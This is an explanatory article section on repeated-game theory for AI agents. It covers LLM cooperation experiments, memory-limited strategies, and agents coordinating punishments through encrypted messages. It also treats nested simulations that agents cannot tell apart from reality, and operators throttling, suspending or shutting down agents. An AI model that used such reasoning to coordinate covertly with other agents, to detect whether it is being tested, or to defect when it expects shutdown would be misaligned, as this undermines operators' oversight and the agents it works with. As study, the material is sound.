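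The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game in which three players decide whether to contribute to a common pool, a traveler's dilemma in which two players gain by slightly undercutting each other's claims, and a trust game. With δ at 0.99, two rounds of mutual defection would deter a deviation from full cooperation in all four games, so two rounds of history should be enough to support full cooperation.

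Seven models played each game, which gives 28 combinations of model and game. Liu and colleagues report that cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of them. The table shows the share of cooperative actions in some of the combinations.

| Game | Model | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Mistral-7B | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.3% |
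| Prisoner's dilemma | Each of the other five models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods game | GPT-OSS-120B | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Public goods game | Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust game | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Trust game | Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
| Trust game | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 98.0% | 90.2% | 98.3% |

The effect is large in some games and absent in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, only two of the seven models cooperated less. The count of 18 also includes small declines, such as Mistral-7B's fall from 37.8 to 34.8 percent in the trust game. A short history usually increased cooperation compared with no history. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 2.7 percent of its choices when it saw no history and in 100 percent when it saw one round.

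Liu and colleagues think that a long record keeps old defections visible. When one agent defects and the other retaliates, both actions stay in the text for up to 80 rounds and make further defection look normal. With a two-round record, the exchange soon disappears and the agents can start again.

The researchers also tested whether the content or the length of the record caused the drop in cooperation. They gave agents in the trust game an 80-round history in which all but the most recent rounds were invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially even though the record was as long as before, which is good evidence that the content matters. But the agents may simply continue whatever pattern they see, so the result doesn't show that they reason well about a clean record.

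The agents' written reasoning also changed. As the visible history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's use of words such as "trust" and "mutual" fell by 57 percent, while words such as "betray" and "risk" became slightly less common. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents stopped thinking about future cooperation rather than becoming more suspicious. When agents answered without written reasoning, cooperation often held up better. One exception was Gemma-3-12B in the public goods game with 80 rounds visible, which cooperated 53 percent of the time with reasoning and never without it.

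Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose to at least 95 percent in all four games, including the three it hadn't trained on. But 98 percent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned mainly to cooperate. They acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out. Two copies of a model that always cooperates would score as well as two copies that cooperate because they expect retaliation, but only the second pair would deter a defector.

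All seven are open models, and none is among the strongest systems of 2026, so the percentages may not hold for newer agents. Still, the experiment separates two uses of a log that the theory treats as one. An auditor trying to identify a defector benefits from a long, complete record, but the agents themselves may cooperate better if they see only the last few rounds. An operator can keep the full log and give the agents a short extract.

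## How do limits on computation change what agents can threaten?

To carry out a threat, a player has to remember that an offense happened and how much of the punishment is left. Some punishments also require random choices that the offender can't predict, or several punishers who coordinate their actions. All of this takes memory and computing time, which players may lack or prefer not to use.

### A punishment as a machine

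Game theorists often measure the complexity of a strategy by the number of states in the smallest machine, or finite automaton, that can carry it out. Each state has an action attached to it, and a rule gives the next state for each action the other player might take. This machine punishes for two rounds:

| State | Action | Next state if the other player cooperates | Next state if the other player defects |
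|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating (start) | C | Cooperating | First punishment round |
| First punishment round | D | Second punishment round | Second punishment round |
| Second punishment round | D | Cooperating | Cooperating |

A machine that punishes for k rounds needs k + 1 states, so one that punishes for two rounds needs three. A machine that always defects or always cooperates needs only one.

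### Players who prefer smaller machines

*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies players who care first about their long-run average payoff and, if two machines do equally well, prefer the one with fewer states. Even this very weak preference is enough to undo ordinary finite punishment. When two of the machines above meet, both cooperate in every round and never enter the punishment states. Either player can delete those states, keep a one-state machine that always cooperates, and still average 3. But once A has done so, B can defect in every round and average 5.

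The players can avoid this by going through the punishment before anyone has done anything wrong. Suppose both machines start in the first punishment round, and each moves on from a punishment round only if the other player defects in it, and otherwise goes back to the first. Both machines then defect for two rounds and cooperate from the third round on, so each player still averages 3. The table shows how different machines for B do against this one.

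| B's machine | States | B's payoffs | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | 3 | 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 5, … | 2.33 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |

A two-state machine can't average 3 either, because it can't count two rounds of mutual defection and then cooperate. Both players therefore keep all three states. A single round of punishment, which was just enough under the limit of means, now fails because a machine that always defects gets 1, 5, 1, 5, … against it. This also averages 3 and takes one state instead of two.

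*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) analyzes games like this, in which two players choose their machines once and simultaneously. For symmetric games with two actions per player, it finds that every equilibrium payoff lies on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or take turns defecting alone. They can't combine mutual cooperation with rounds in which only A defects.

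This rules out the agreement with payoffs (4, 1.5), in which B always cooperates and A alternates between cooperating and defecting. B needs separate states for the two kinds of round only to detect whether A defects out of turn. A smaller machine that treats both kinds of round alike gives B the same payoff, so B switches to it, and A can then defect in every round.

Rubinstein's own solution from 1986 is stricter, because each player's machine has to be optimal at every stage, not only at the start. After the two opening rounds, the players no longer use their punishment states, so a player who can still change machines deletes them. Rubinstein finds that cooperation can't be the outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma under this requirement.

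### When memory has a price

Hernández and Solan (2018), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They subtract a small amount from a player's average payoff for each state in the player's machine. As this amount falls toward zero, two players can get as close as they like, in equilibrium, to any feasible payoff profile that gives each of them more than the minmax payoff, calculated for punishers who use fixed actions. The total deduction for memory also falls toward zero, and the agreement worth (4, 1.5) is possible again.

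Two assumptions explain the difference. Rubinstein and Abreu's players would build an enormous machine to gain a cent, because they count states only to break ties between machines with equal payoffs. Hernández and Solan's players use a larger machine only if it raises their payoff enough to justify the extra states. They can also choose their machines at random, whereas Rubinstein and Abreu's players cannot.

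The equilibrium begins with a round of mutual punishment, which shows that both machines can punish. The machines then play a long, fixed sequence of actions, which Hernández and Solan call babbling. After that, they repeat the cycle of actions that gives the players the agreed payoffs. To save memory, each machine reuses some of its babbling states for this cycle. A player who knew which states the other machine reuses could exploit them, but each player chooses these states at random from a long list. The other player is unlikely to guess them, and the gain from using a machine large enough to cover all the possibilities wouldn't justify the extra memory.

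Rubinstein and Abreu objected that randomizing is itself complex, so players who want simple strategies would avoid it. Hernández and Solan answer that whoever designs the machine may have far more computing capacity than the machine itself, and give the example of an employer who trains a salesperson to follow instructions. A developer who deploys a small AI agent is in much the same position.

Their theorem leaves out punishments that require unpredictable actions, such as B tossing a coin to hold A to 1/2 when A wins by matching B's choice. A machine with a fixed number of states can't produce endless randomness, so a player with a larger machine might learn its pattern. The punisher can make this harder by picking the machine at random. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) shows that in games of pure conflict, the larger machine gains no advantage in the limit as both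 machines grow, even if its size is the square or cube of the other's. A punisher with a very large machine therefore doesn't need to match the offender's memory, but the result gives no guarantee for small machines.

A hard limit on memory can help players cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma that lasts exactly 100 rounds, the best reply to grim trigger is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which brings 302 points instead of 300. A machine needs 100 states to do this, because it has to count the rounds. If no machine can have more than 99 states, cooperating throughout is a best reply, and two grim-trigger machines form a Nash equilibrium. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* studies how such limits change the payoffs players can reach.

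### Finding an equilibrium with three or more players

A player with enough memory to follow an equilibrium strategy still has to find one. This is easy with two players. The punisher finds the harshest punishment by solving a game of pure conflict against the offender, which can be done quickly with a standard method called linear programming. Michael Littman and Peter Stone used this approach to design a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium of any two-player repeated game.

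Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, show that the problem is much harder with three or more players. Even approximating a minmax payoff is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. Their proof uses one of these problems, coloring the points of a network with three colors so that linked points always differ. They turn it into a game in which two punishers each name a point and a color. The third player wins if they guess a point that one of the punishers named, or if the punishers' colors break the rules. In a network of n points, the punishers can hold the third player to a payoff of 1/n if a valid coloring exists. Otherwise the third player can get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Calculating the minmax payoff closely enough to tell these cases apart would therefore determine whether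 the network can be colored.

Players might still find an equilibrium that doesn't use the harshest punishment. Borgs and colleagues rule out a fast general method for finding one too, by adding a "kibitzer", an onlooker who gives advice, to any two-player game. In each round, the kibitzer names one of the two players and an action. That player pays the kibitzer whatever they would have gained in the original game by choosing that action instead. If they would have lost, the kibitzer pays them the amount of the loss. These payments are the only payoffs.

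If A and B cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the kibitzer can name player A and the action "defect" and collect 2 from A. Every player can guarantee an average of 0, and the payoffs add up to 0, so all three get 0 in any equilibrium. The kibitzer could profit if A and B did not play an equilibrium of the single-round game in some round, so they must play one in every round. An algorithm that found an equilibrium of the repeated three-player game would therefore also find one for any single-round game with two players. Such an equilibrium always exists, but researchers know of no fast general method for finding one.

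One objection is that nobody in this game can get more than the minmax payoff, so the players have nothing to lose and the folk theorem guarantees them little. Borgs and colleagues answer this by giving each player an extra option that harms the others slightly without lowering the player's own payoff. Every player then has something to lose, and finding an equilibrium remains just as hard. This hardness applies to methods that must work for every game, so it is no obstacle in the prisoner's dilemma, where the players already know a good strategy. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) still gives the difficulty of calculating minmax payoffs as the reason Littman and Stone's method doesn't extend to more than two players.

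### Punishers who share a secret

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept this proof but dispute its conclusion. They argue that if it matters that players can find an equilibrium quickly, then the players' computing power is limited, and so is a deviator's. They therefore consider only deviations that a program can carry out in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game and the number of rounds played. They also let players keep private information from one round to the next. If secure public-key encryption exists, a fast algorithm can then find an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of players. In an approximate equilibrium, a player can gain at most a small amount, ε, per round on average by deviating.

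The extra memory helps because punishers can use it to coordinate. Suppose A, B and C each choose heads or tails. A gets 1 if B and C choose differently or if A matches them both, and 0 otherwise. If B and C toss separate coins, they differ half the time and A matches them in half of the remaining rounds, so A averages 3/4. If they follow the same secret coin toss, A averages only 1/2. Punishers who share their random choices act like a single player, so linear programming can find their harshest punishment quickly.

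But B and C have no private channel, and A sees every move they make. Halpern and colleagues solve this with cryptography.

1. Everyone repeats an agreed sequence of actions.
2. If A deviates, B and C use their moves to send messages, with some actions standing for 0 and the others for 1. Each first sends a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. One of them then picks a random number, called a seed, and sends it to the other in encrypted form.
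3. B and C put the seed and the round number into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the seed. They both get the same output and use it to choose their punishing actions together.

This threat works only if A can't break the encryption. An agent with enough computing power to break it would know every joint move in advance and get 1 in every round of the example instead of 1/2.

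In the first version of the strategy, the punishment never ends. B and C may lose by carrying it out, so the threat may not be credible. In the second version, B and C punish for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreed sequence. Nobody punishes them if they refuse to punish, but they can gain from refusing only during the rounds the punishment would have lasted. For a sufficiently patient player, those rounds make up a tiny share of the future.

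In the costly-punishment game at δ = 0.999, for example, the column player gains 2 points by refusing to punish for one round, which is worth 0.002 per round on average. This is enough to break an exact equilibrium, but it is well within a tolerance of 0.01. Halpern and colleagues therefore don't need the rewards and restarts that Fudenberg and Maskin needed, but punishers may still have a small reason not to punish.

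Ending the punishment also limits the damage from a leaked key. Once B has sent a public key, some program A could run contains the matching secret key, even if A has no fast way to find that program. The credibility test has to allow for A switching to it. B and C therefore create new keys for each punishment, so knowing the old ones doesn't help A the next time.

The punishment can't be too short, because A can collect high payoffs while the others exchange keys. Suppose three players have up to ten actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, with a minmax payoff of 0. If the tolerance is 0.1 and the key exchange takes 1,000 rounds, the formulas in the proof give a punishment of about 100,000 rounds. They also require players to discount each round by no more than about one part in 64 million. In practice, a much shorter punishment and much less patience may be enough. The proof covers only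 sufficiently large games.

Both theorems are correct, but they set different standards for an equilibrium. Borgs and colleagues require an equilibrium to withstand every deviation, however much computation it takes. The other theorem's weaker standard suits agents with similar resources, but it is less reassuring if one agent can secretly use far more computing power than the others expect.

### Simulations in place of rounds

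Computing power can also create threats between agents that meet only once. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider AI agents whose programs a device can copy and run. Before the agents act, the device shows them a simulation of their meeting. A single simulation creates no threat, because agents who see it know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do, so in the prisoner's dilemma they both defect.

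Now suppose the simulated agents first watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, the device runs another simulation with probability p and otherwise runs none, so the chain eventually ends. The agents at the deepest level see nothing and act first. The agents at each higher level then act after seeing what happened at every level below, ending with the real agents. All the agents want the highest real payoff, which depends only on the real agents' actions, but no agent can tell whether it is real.

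Consider an agent that has seen only cooperation and is thinking of defecting. With probability 1 − p it is real and gains 2 points. With probability p(1 − p) it is one level below reality, and with probability p²(1 − p) two levels below. Suppose agents answer a defection by defecting for the next two levels up. In either of those simulations, the agent's defection leads the real agents to defect, which costs it 2 points. Defecting doesn't pay if

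2(1 − p) ≤ 2(1 − p)(p + p²).

This is the condition for a two-round punishment, with p in place of δ, so p must be at least 0.618. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the match with repeated games is exact for any stage game and any number of players. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last, and the folk theorem also applies.

More simulations have the same effect as more patience. The device runs an average of p/(1 − p) simulations before each real decision, or about 1.6 at p = 0.618 and 99 at p = 0.99. An agreement that only very patient players could sustain therefore takes a lot of computing.

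A fixed computing budget can also undermine cooperation. Suppose the device runs at most three nested simulations, each with probability 0.8. Agents who see three simulations know that they are real, so they defect. Agents who see two know that any agents above them will defect whatever happens, so they defect too. The same reasoning applies down to the deepest level, just as it applies back to the first round when players know which round is the last.

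The depth of simulation can still be finite as long as the agents can't predict where it ends. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a human overseer who pulls a lever to start each simulation and loses patience at some uncertain point. The agents can still cooperate if they always think another level above them is sufficiently likely.

The simulations must also be realistic enough that agents can't recognize them. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob each give a trusted third party, Cecile, a program that decides how much to donate to charity. The programs receive only the results of earlier simulations, so they can't tell whether a run is real. If the programs had to send the money from their owners' bank accounts, Cecile would also need to simulate the banks' systems convincingly.

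### Throttling as a punishment

An operator can also use computing power to punish an agent by throttling it, which means cutting its computing budget for a while. Suppose this costs B c points per round for k rounds, while both agents continue to cooperate. A single defection gains B 2 points, so it doesn't pay if

c(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ 2.

With c = 1 and δ = 0.95, two rounds of throttling reduce B's payoff by 1.85 points and three reduce it by 2.71, so three rounds are needed to deter B. Mutual defection deters B in only two rounds, but it hurts A as much as B. The table leaves out the 3 points that A loses from the original defection.

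| Response to one defection by B | Rounds | Discounted loss to B | Discounted loss to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | 3 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Mutual defection | 2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Throttling doesn't deter B from defecting repeatedly if A keeps cooperating. B gets 5 in every round and loses only 1 to throttling, which leaves 4, compared with 3 from cooperating. Throttling B for longer doesn't help, because B still gains by defecting in every round. The operator can instead add the cuts together, so that an agent with three recent offenses loses 3 points per round and is left with 2. Alternatively, A can stop cooperating with an agent that defects while it is being throttled. Mutual defection then lowers A's payoff only if throttling has failed.

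Throttling also reduces the points lost to false alarms. If false alarms still occur in 5 percent of rounds and the operator throttles only the agent named in the log, for three rounds, each agent averages 2.93 points per round, compared with 2.83 when every alarm leads to two rounds of mutual defection. The average rises to 2.98 if the named agent must instead cooperate while the other defects, because the other agent then receives most of the points the named agent loses, while under throttling no one receives them.

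If A depends on B's work, throttling B will hurt A too. With these numbers, A still does better than under mutual defection as long as it loses less than about 1.4 points in each throttled round.

All these figures come from assumed payoffs, not from experiments with throttled AI agents. In particular, c would have to be measured, because an agent that uses only a small part of its budget might lose nothing, while one that needs all of it might fail at its task.

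A severe cut in computing power could also take away an agent's ability to punish. If B needs three states for a two-round punishment but has room for only one, it has to always cooperate or always defect. If it always cooperates, A can exploit it. If it always defects, the operator may record new offenses and throttle it again. A throttled agent might also be too slow to decrypt a seed and join a coordinated punishment. To avoid this, the operator has to leave the agent enough computing power to carry out its threats.

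## What happens when the interaction can end or an agent can be shut down?

Every punishment described so far has to be carried out in later rounds. If an operator is about to retire an agent, there may be no later rounds. How much this weakens cooperation depends mostly on whether the agents know when the interaction will end. Shutting an agent down can also be a way to punish it.

### When everyone knows the last round

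Suppose two players know that their prisoner's dilemma lasts exactly ten rounds. Nobody can retaliate after round 10, so both defect in it, whatever has happened before. Both can foresee this in round 9, and nothing they do then will change it, so they defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. This argument, called backward induction, leaves only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which both players always defect. Modica shows that the argument works for any known number of rounds and any stage game with a single equilibrium.

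In a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, even threats that nobody would carry out can't sustain cooperation. In the last round in which some player is supposed to cooperate, that player gains by defecting instead. Both players were going to defect in every later round anyway, so the worst punishment is the same payoff of 1 per round that the player would have gotten by cooperating. Every Nash equilibrium therefore leads to defection in every round.

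An empty threat can work in other games. Modica lowers the payoff of a lone defector to 4 and adds a third action, P, that hurts both players. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B plays C | B plays D | B plays P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays C | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | −1, 0 |
| A plays D | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| A plays P | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game lasts two rounds. Each player cooperates in round 1, then plays D in round 2 if the other cooperated and P if not. Players who follow this strategy get 3 and then 1, a total of 4. A player who defects in round 1 gets 4 and then at most −1, a total of at most 3. Neither player gains by deviating, so this is a Nash equilibrium with cooperation in round 1.

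The strategy of punishing a round-1 defection with P isn't subgame-perfect. If B defects in round 1, A is supposed to play P in round 2, which gives A 0, but D would give A 1. D is better for A than P whatever B does, and there is no third round in which anyone could punish A for not playing P. B can foresee this, so the threat doesn't deter B, and both players defect in both rounds.

### Credible threats at the end

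In the last round, players will carry out a threat only if it is an equilibrium of the stage game. They therefore need at least two such equilibria, one worse than the other. Modica's notes give an example, taken from Osborne and Rubinstein, with a different third action, E. If both players choose E, each gets 0.5, and if only one does, both get 0. The other payoffs are as before. Mutual defection, worth 1 each, is still an equilibrium, and mutual E is now one too.

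Suppose this game lasts ten rounds that all count equally. The players agree to cooperate for eight rounds and defect in the last two. If either deviates, both play E for two rounds and then return to the schedule. A player who defects in round 8 gains 1 point and then loses half a point in each of rounds 9 and 10, so the net gain is zero. Defecting earlier is worse, because E then replaces at least one round of cooperation. Neither player gains by skipping the punishment, since any other action against E brings 0. A two-round punishment can thus support cooperation even when both players know which round is last. The players average 2.6 points per round, or 2.96 if the game lasts 100 rounds.

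*Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1985) proved a general version of this result. If there are two players and each gets different payoffs in at least two equilibria of the stage game, then a long enough repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with payoffs as close as desired to any strictly individually rational payoff profile. With more players, the theorem also requires full dimensionality.

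*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) explains why the proof works. Far from the end, players can use the same punishments as in an endless game. Near the end, they threaten to play the offender's worst equilibrium for a fixed number of rounds. That number doesn't grow with the length of the game, so in a long game these last rounds barely affect the average payoff.

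Smith also found a weaker condition that is both necessary and sufficient. In his three-player example, player 3 has two equilibrium payoffs in a single round, 2 and 3, while the others always get 2. The prospect of getting 3 rather than 2 in the final rounds can induce player 3 to take an unattractive action just before them. While player 3 does so, player 2's equilibrium payoff drops from 2 to 1, which can serve as a threat. Players 2 and 3 can then threaten player 1 in the same way. Without discounting, player 2 has more than one possible equilibrium payoff only in games of at least 5 rounds, and player 1 only in games of at least 19.

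If no such chain reaches everyone, the players left out get their one-round equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game lasts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the chain reaches neither player, so both get that payoff.

An operator can supply the missing threat. In their later synthesis, Benoît and Krishna treat a repeated game as a finite game followed by an "end-game", and show that cooperation depends on whether the end-game contains a severe enough threat. For example, an operator could give each agent a 2-point bonus after the last round of a prisoner's dilemma unless the log shows that it defected first. An agent that defects in the last round gains 2 points from defecting but loses the 2-point bonus. An agent that defects earlier also faces retaliation for the rest of the game.

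### Players who don't reason backward

Backward induction assumes that players take every available gain, however small, and are sure that the others will too. Players who ignore gains that are tiny when averaged over all rounds, as in the approximate equilibria of Halpern and colleagues, can cooperate throughout a long game. Benoît and Krishna object that a gain that is small compared with the whole game may be large compared with what remains of it.

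A little doubt about the other player can also deter deviation. Benoît and Krishna consider players who have a small chance of being indifferent among all outcomes and therefore willing to carry out any punishment. Suppose a player can gain 2 points by deviating, and such an opponent would respond by taking away 1 point per round until the end. If the chance of facing such an opponent is 1 percent, the expected loss is 0.01 points per remaining round, so at least 200 rounds must remain to offset the gain.

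Mehmet Mars Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, restricts what players can choose instead. In his "simple Nash equilibrium", a player picks one probability of following a rule and uses that probability in every round. If the rule is grim trigger, the alternative is to do the opposite of what grim trigger prescribes. Seven finds that two players who always follow grim trigger over H rounds are in equilibrium if and only if

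(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

To see why, suppose a player becomes slightly less reliable. The first lapse is about equally likely to fall in any of the H rounds, so on average (H − 1)/2 rounds of punishment follow it. The player gains T − R from the lapse and loses R − P in each of those rounds. With the standard payoffs, the average loss is at least as large as the gain when 2(H − 1) ≥ 4, so three rounds are enough.

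| First lapse in round | Gain | Later loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The three cases average zero. Under subgame perfection, the player would choose the last row, cooperating twice and then defecting. Seven's concept doesn't allow this, because defecting more often in round 3 means also defecting more often in rounds 1 and 2.

His result may therefore apply to agents that follow one rule throughout, perhaps because they can't tell which round it is. It doesn't show that cooperation is safe from an agent that can keep track of the rounds. A language model whose prompt gives the number of rounds has the information it needs to defect only in the last one.

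### When the end comes at random

A game that continues with probability 0.9 after each round lasts ten rounds on average, the same as the game at the start of this section. But no round is certain to be the last, so a player who defects always risks retaliation. An average of ten rounds is far more than the players need to sustain cooperation.

If players discount only because the game might end, they expect it to last 1/(1 − δ) rounds, including the current one. The earlier thresholds for the standard prisoner's dilemma can therefore be restated as expected numbers of rounds. A two-round punishment deters defection if the players expect at least 2.6 rounds, a three-round punishment if they expect at least 2.2, and an endless one if they expect at least 2. Players must expect more rounds when the gain from defecting is larger relative to the loss per round of punishment. If the gain is ten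 times the loss, they must expect at least about 14 rounds for a 20-round punishment to deter defection, and at least 11 for an endless one.

These are averages, and many punishments will never finish. At the threshold for three rounds, the game has a 16 percent chance of lasting long enough to complete all three. The threat still deters defection because the calculation already includes the chance of a shorter punishment.

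The risk of shutdown makes agents discount future payoffs more than impatience alone would. Suppose two agents have a δ of 0.95 without this risk. After each round, the operator may shut down either one, independently of the other, and the interaction ends if either is shut down. Their effective δ is 0.95 times the chance that neither is shut down after a given round.

| Risk of shutdown per round, for each agent | Effective δ | Shortest punishment that deters |
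|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 2 rounds |
| 10% | 0.77 | 2 rounds |
| 20% | 0.61 | 3 rounds |
| 25% | 0.53 | 4 rounds |
| 30% | 0.47 | No length is enough |

Replacing an agent can harm cooperation less than shutting it down. If a successor takes over B's role and record, A still has a partner who can retaliate, so the risk to B doesn't make A less patient. It does make B less patient, unless B cares about what its successor gets.

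As with nested simulations, a fixed upper limit on the number of rounds makes backward induction possible again. If the operator may stop the agents at any time but will certainly stop them after round 1,000, they will defect from the start. An operator who wants agents to deter each other therefore has a reason not to announce a maximum.

Even without a maximum number of rounds, a rising risk that the interaction will end can undo cooperation. In an example by Benoît and Krishna, the chance of another round starts near 1 and falls toward 1/2 without reaching it. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player, mutual defection is worth 0, and a lone defector gets x while the other player gets −3. If x is 5, grim trigger sustains cooperation only when the chance of another round is at least 0.6. However slowly the risk rises, that chance eventually falls below 0.6 and cooperation fails from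 then on. The players can foresee this and defect from the beginning. If x is 4, the chance only has to be at least 0.5, which it always is, so the players can cooperate in every round. If an operator becomes more likely to replace an agent as the agent ages, the rising risk could therefore end the agent's cooperation long before its replacement or have no effect, depending on the payoffs.

An agent's own defection may also end the interaction. Seven analyzes two players who share a resource. In each round, each player either uses it sparingly or uses it up, and the game ends once either player uses it up. If the resource is worth g, a player who uses it up alone gets 5g and the other gets g. If both use it up in the same round, each gets 2g. Suppose g is 1 in round 1, 2 in round 2 and so on, and sparing use brings each player 0.5 per round. If both waited until round 100 to use up the resource,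 each would get 200 from it. Yet Seven's theorem implies that in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, both use it up immediately, for every δ below 1.

Neither player can retaliate after the game has ended. Eventually the resource is worth so much that players would rather take it than wait, because they discount later payoffs. Each player then wants to take it one round before the other, and repeating this reasoning for each earlier round leads both to want to take it in round 1. Patience doesn't prevent this, but an operator could, because its sanctions don't depend on the game continuing.

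### Suspension or permanent shutdown

An operator who punishes an agent by shutting it down has to decide how long the shutdown should last. Suppose the agent gets 0 in each round it is offline. This is less than its minmax payoff of 1, so the operator can punish the agent more severely than any other player could.

With accurate records, an agent in the standard prisoner's dilemma gains 2 points by defecting and loses 3 in each round of suspension. One round of suspension is enough to deter defection if 2 ≤ 3δ, or δ ≥ 0.667. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.457, and permanent shutdown is enough if δ is at least 0.4. Compared with two rounds, permanent shutdown therefore makes a difference only for agents with a δ between 0.4 and 0.457, who expect the interaction to last fewer than two rounds, including the current one. It is excessive for more patient agents. At δ = 0.95, one round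 of suspension takes away 2.85 points and permanent shutdown takes away 57, when defecting gains only 2.

Taking the offender offline may also leave the other agent without a partner. Suppose both agents get 0 while the offender is offline, and a false alarm follows 5 percent or 1 percent of cooperative rounds. The table shows the average value per round for two agents who always cooperate, at δ = 0.95.

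| Length of shutdown | Smallest δ that deters, with accurate records | Value with 5% false alarms | Value with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 0.667 | 2.86 | 2.97 |
| Two rounds | 0.457 | 2.75 | 2.95 |
| Permanent | 0.4 | 1.54 | 2.52 |

With a 5 percent false alarm rate, permanent shutdown destroys almost half the value of cooperation. One-round suspensions destroy less than a twentieth of it and still deter defection if it shows up in the log. A ready replacement would reduce the other agent's loss from a mistaken shutdown, but not the loss to the agent that was shut down.

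Permanent shutdown can also stop an agent that nothing deters, a use these thresholds leave out. If an agent always defects and each offense brings a one-round suspension, its partner suffers a defection every second round. An operator could start with short suspensions and reserve permanent shutdown for repeated offenses. If false alarms occur independently in 5 percent of rounds, a cooperative agent has about a 1 percent chance of three or more in any ten active rounds. Shutting agents down after three offenses in ten active rounds would therefore remove far fewer cooperative agents by mistake than shutting them down after one, and the suspensions would still deter each defection. The rule would be less safe if false alarms had a common cause, such as a faulty logging program.

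No length of shutdown deters an agent that already expects to go offline after the current round. The operator then has to rely on something the agent can still lose, such as the bonus for a clean record.

### What language models do near the end

In experiments with people, cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of known length often breaks down toward the end, and people tend to start defecting earlier as they play more such games. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models show the same pattern. They used five open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Three were trained to reason at length before answering, and two were ordinary instruction-following models.

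Five copies of the same model formed a society. In each episode, every pair of agents played a ten-round match with the standard payoffs, and the prompt stated the exact number of rounds. The agents also saw anonymous records of earlier episodes. The researchers recorded the round in which each agent first defected against each partner and checked whether it came earlier in later episodes.

The agents showed no consistent pattern of that kind. They often defected at scattered points or near the beginning, instead of cooperating for a while and then switching. This is weak evidence that the models can't reason backward, since an agent that reasoned all the way back from the last round would also defect in round 1. But early defection doesn't show that they can, either. In a separate 30-round test, one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, justified defecting by calculating only the expected payoff of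 the current round, which would have led to the same answer in an endless game.

Jung and colleagues also prompted two of the five agents to be "resilient cooperators". They instructed these agents to answer a defection with mild, temporary punishment, such as defecting for one round, and not to exploit the final rounds. The table shows how the other three agents changed compared with a society that had no resilient cooperators.

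| Model | Type | Change in cooperation (percentage points) | Change in round of first defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +14.2 | 1.3 later |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +11.8 | 0.5 later |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.9 | Almost none |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-following | −11.5 | Almost none |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-following | −8.9 | 2.9 earlier |

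Cooperative, forgiving partners helped two models and made two others cooperate less. The experiment can't separate the effect of short punishments from that of the partners' general willingness to cooperate, because the same prompt included instructions for both. In another test, agents received a reminder that the best choice for one round might not give the highest total. Qwen3-8B then cooperated more and defected later, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed less consistently.

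Larger models cooperated much more in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), but they didn't know when the game would end. Seven models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, played 400 prisoner's dilemmas against each other and against copies of themselves. The games used the standard payoffs, and the models could exchange messages. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave the current round number and not the total. Among valid answers, the models cooperated 94.5 percent of the time in rounds 1 and 2 and 89.5 percent in rounds 11 to 15.

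Backward induction gives players no reason to defect when they don't know which round is last, so this result doesn't show that the models would keep cooperating if they knew. The result is consistent with conditional cooperation by players who expect the game to continue. Neither experiment tested this directly by giving the same models the same game with and without an announced end.

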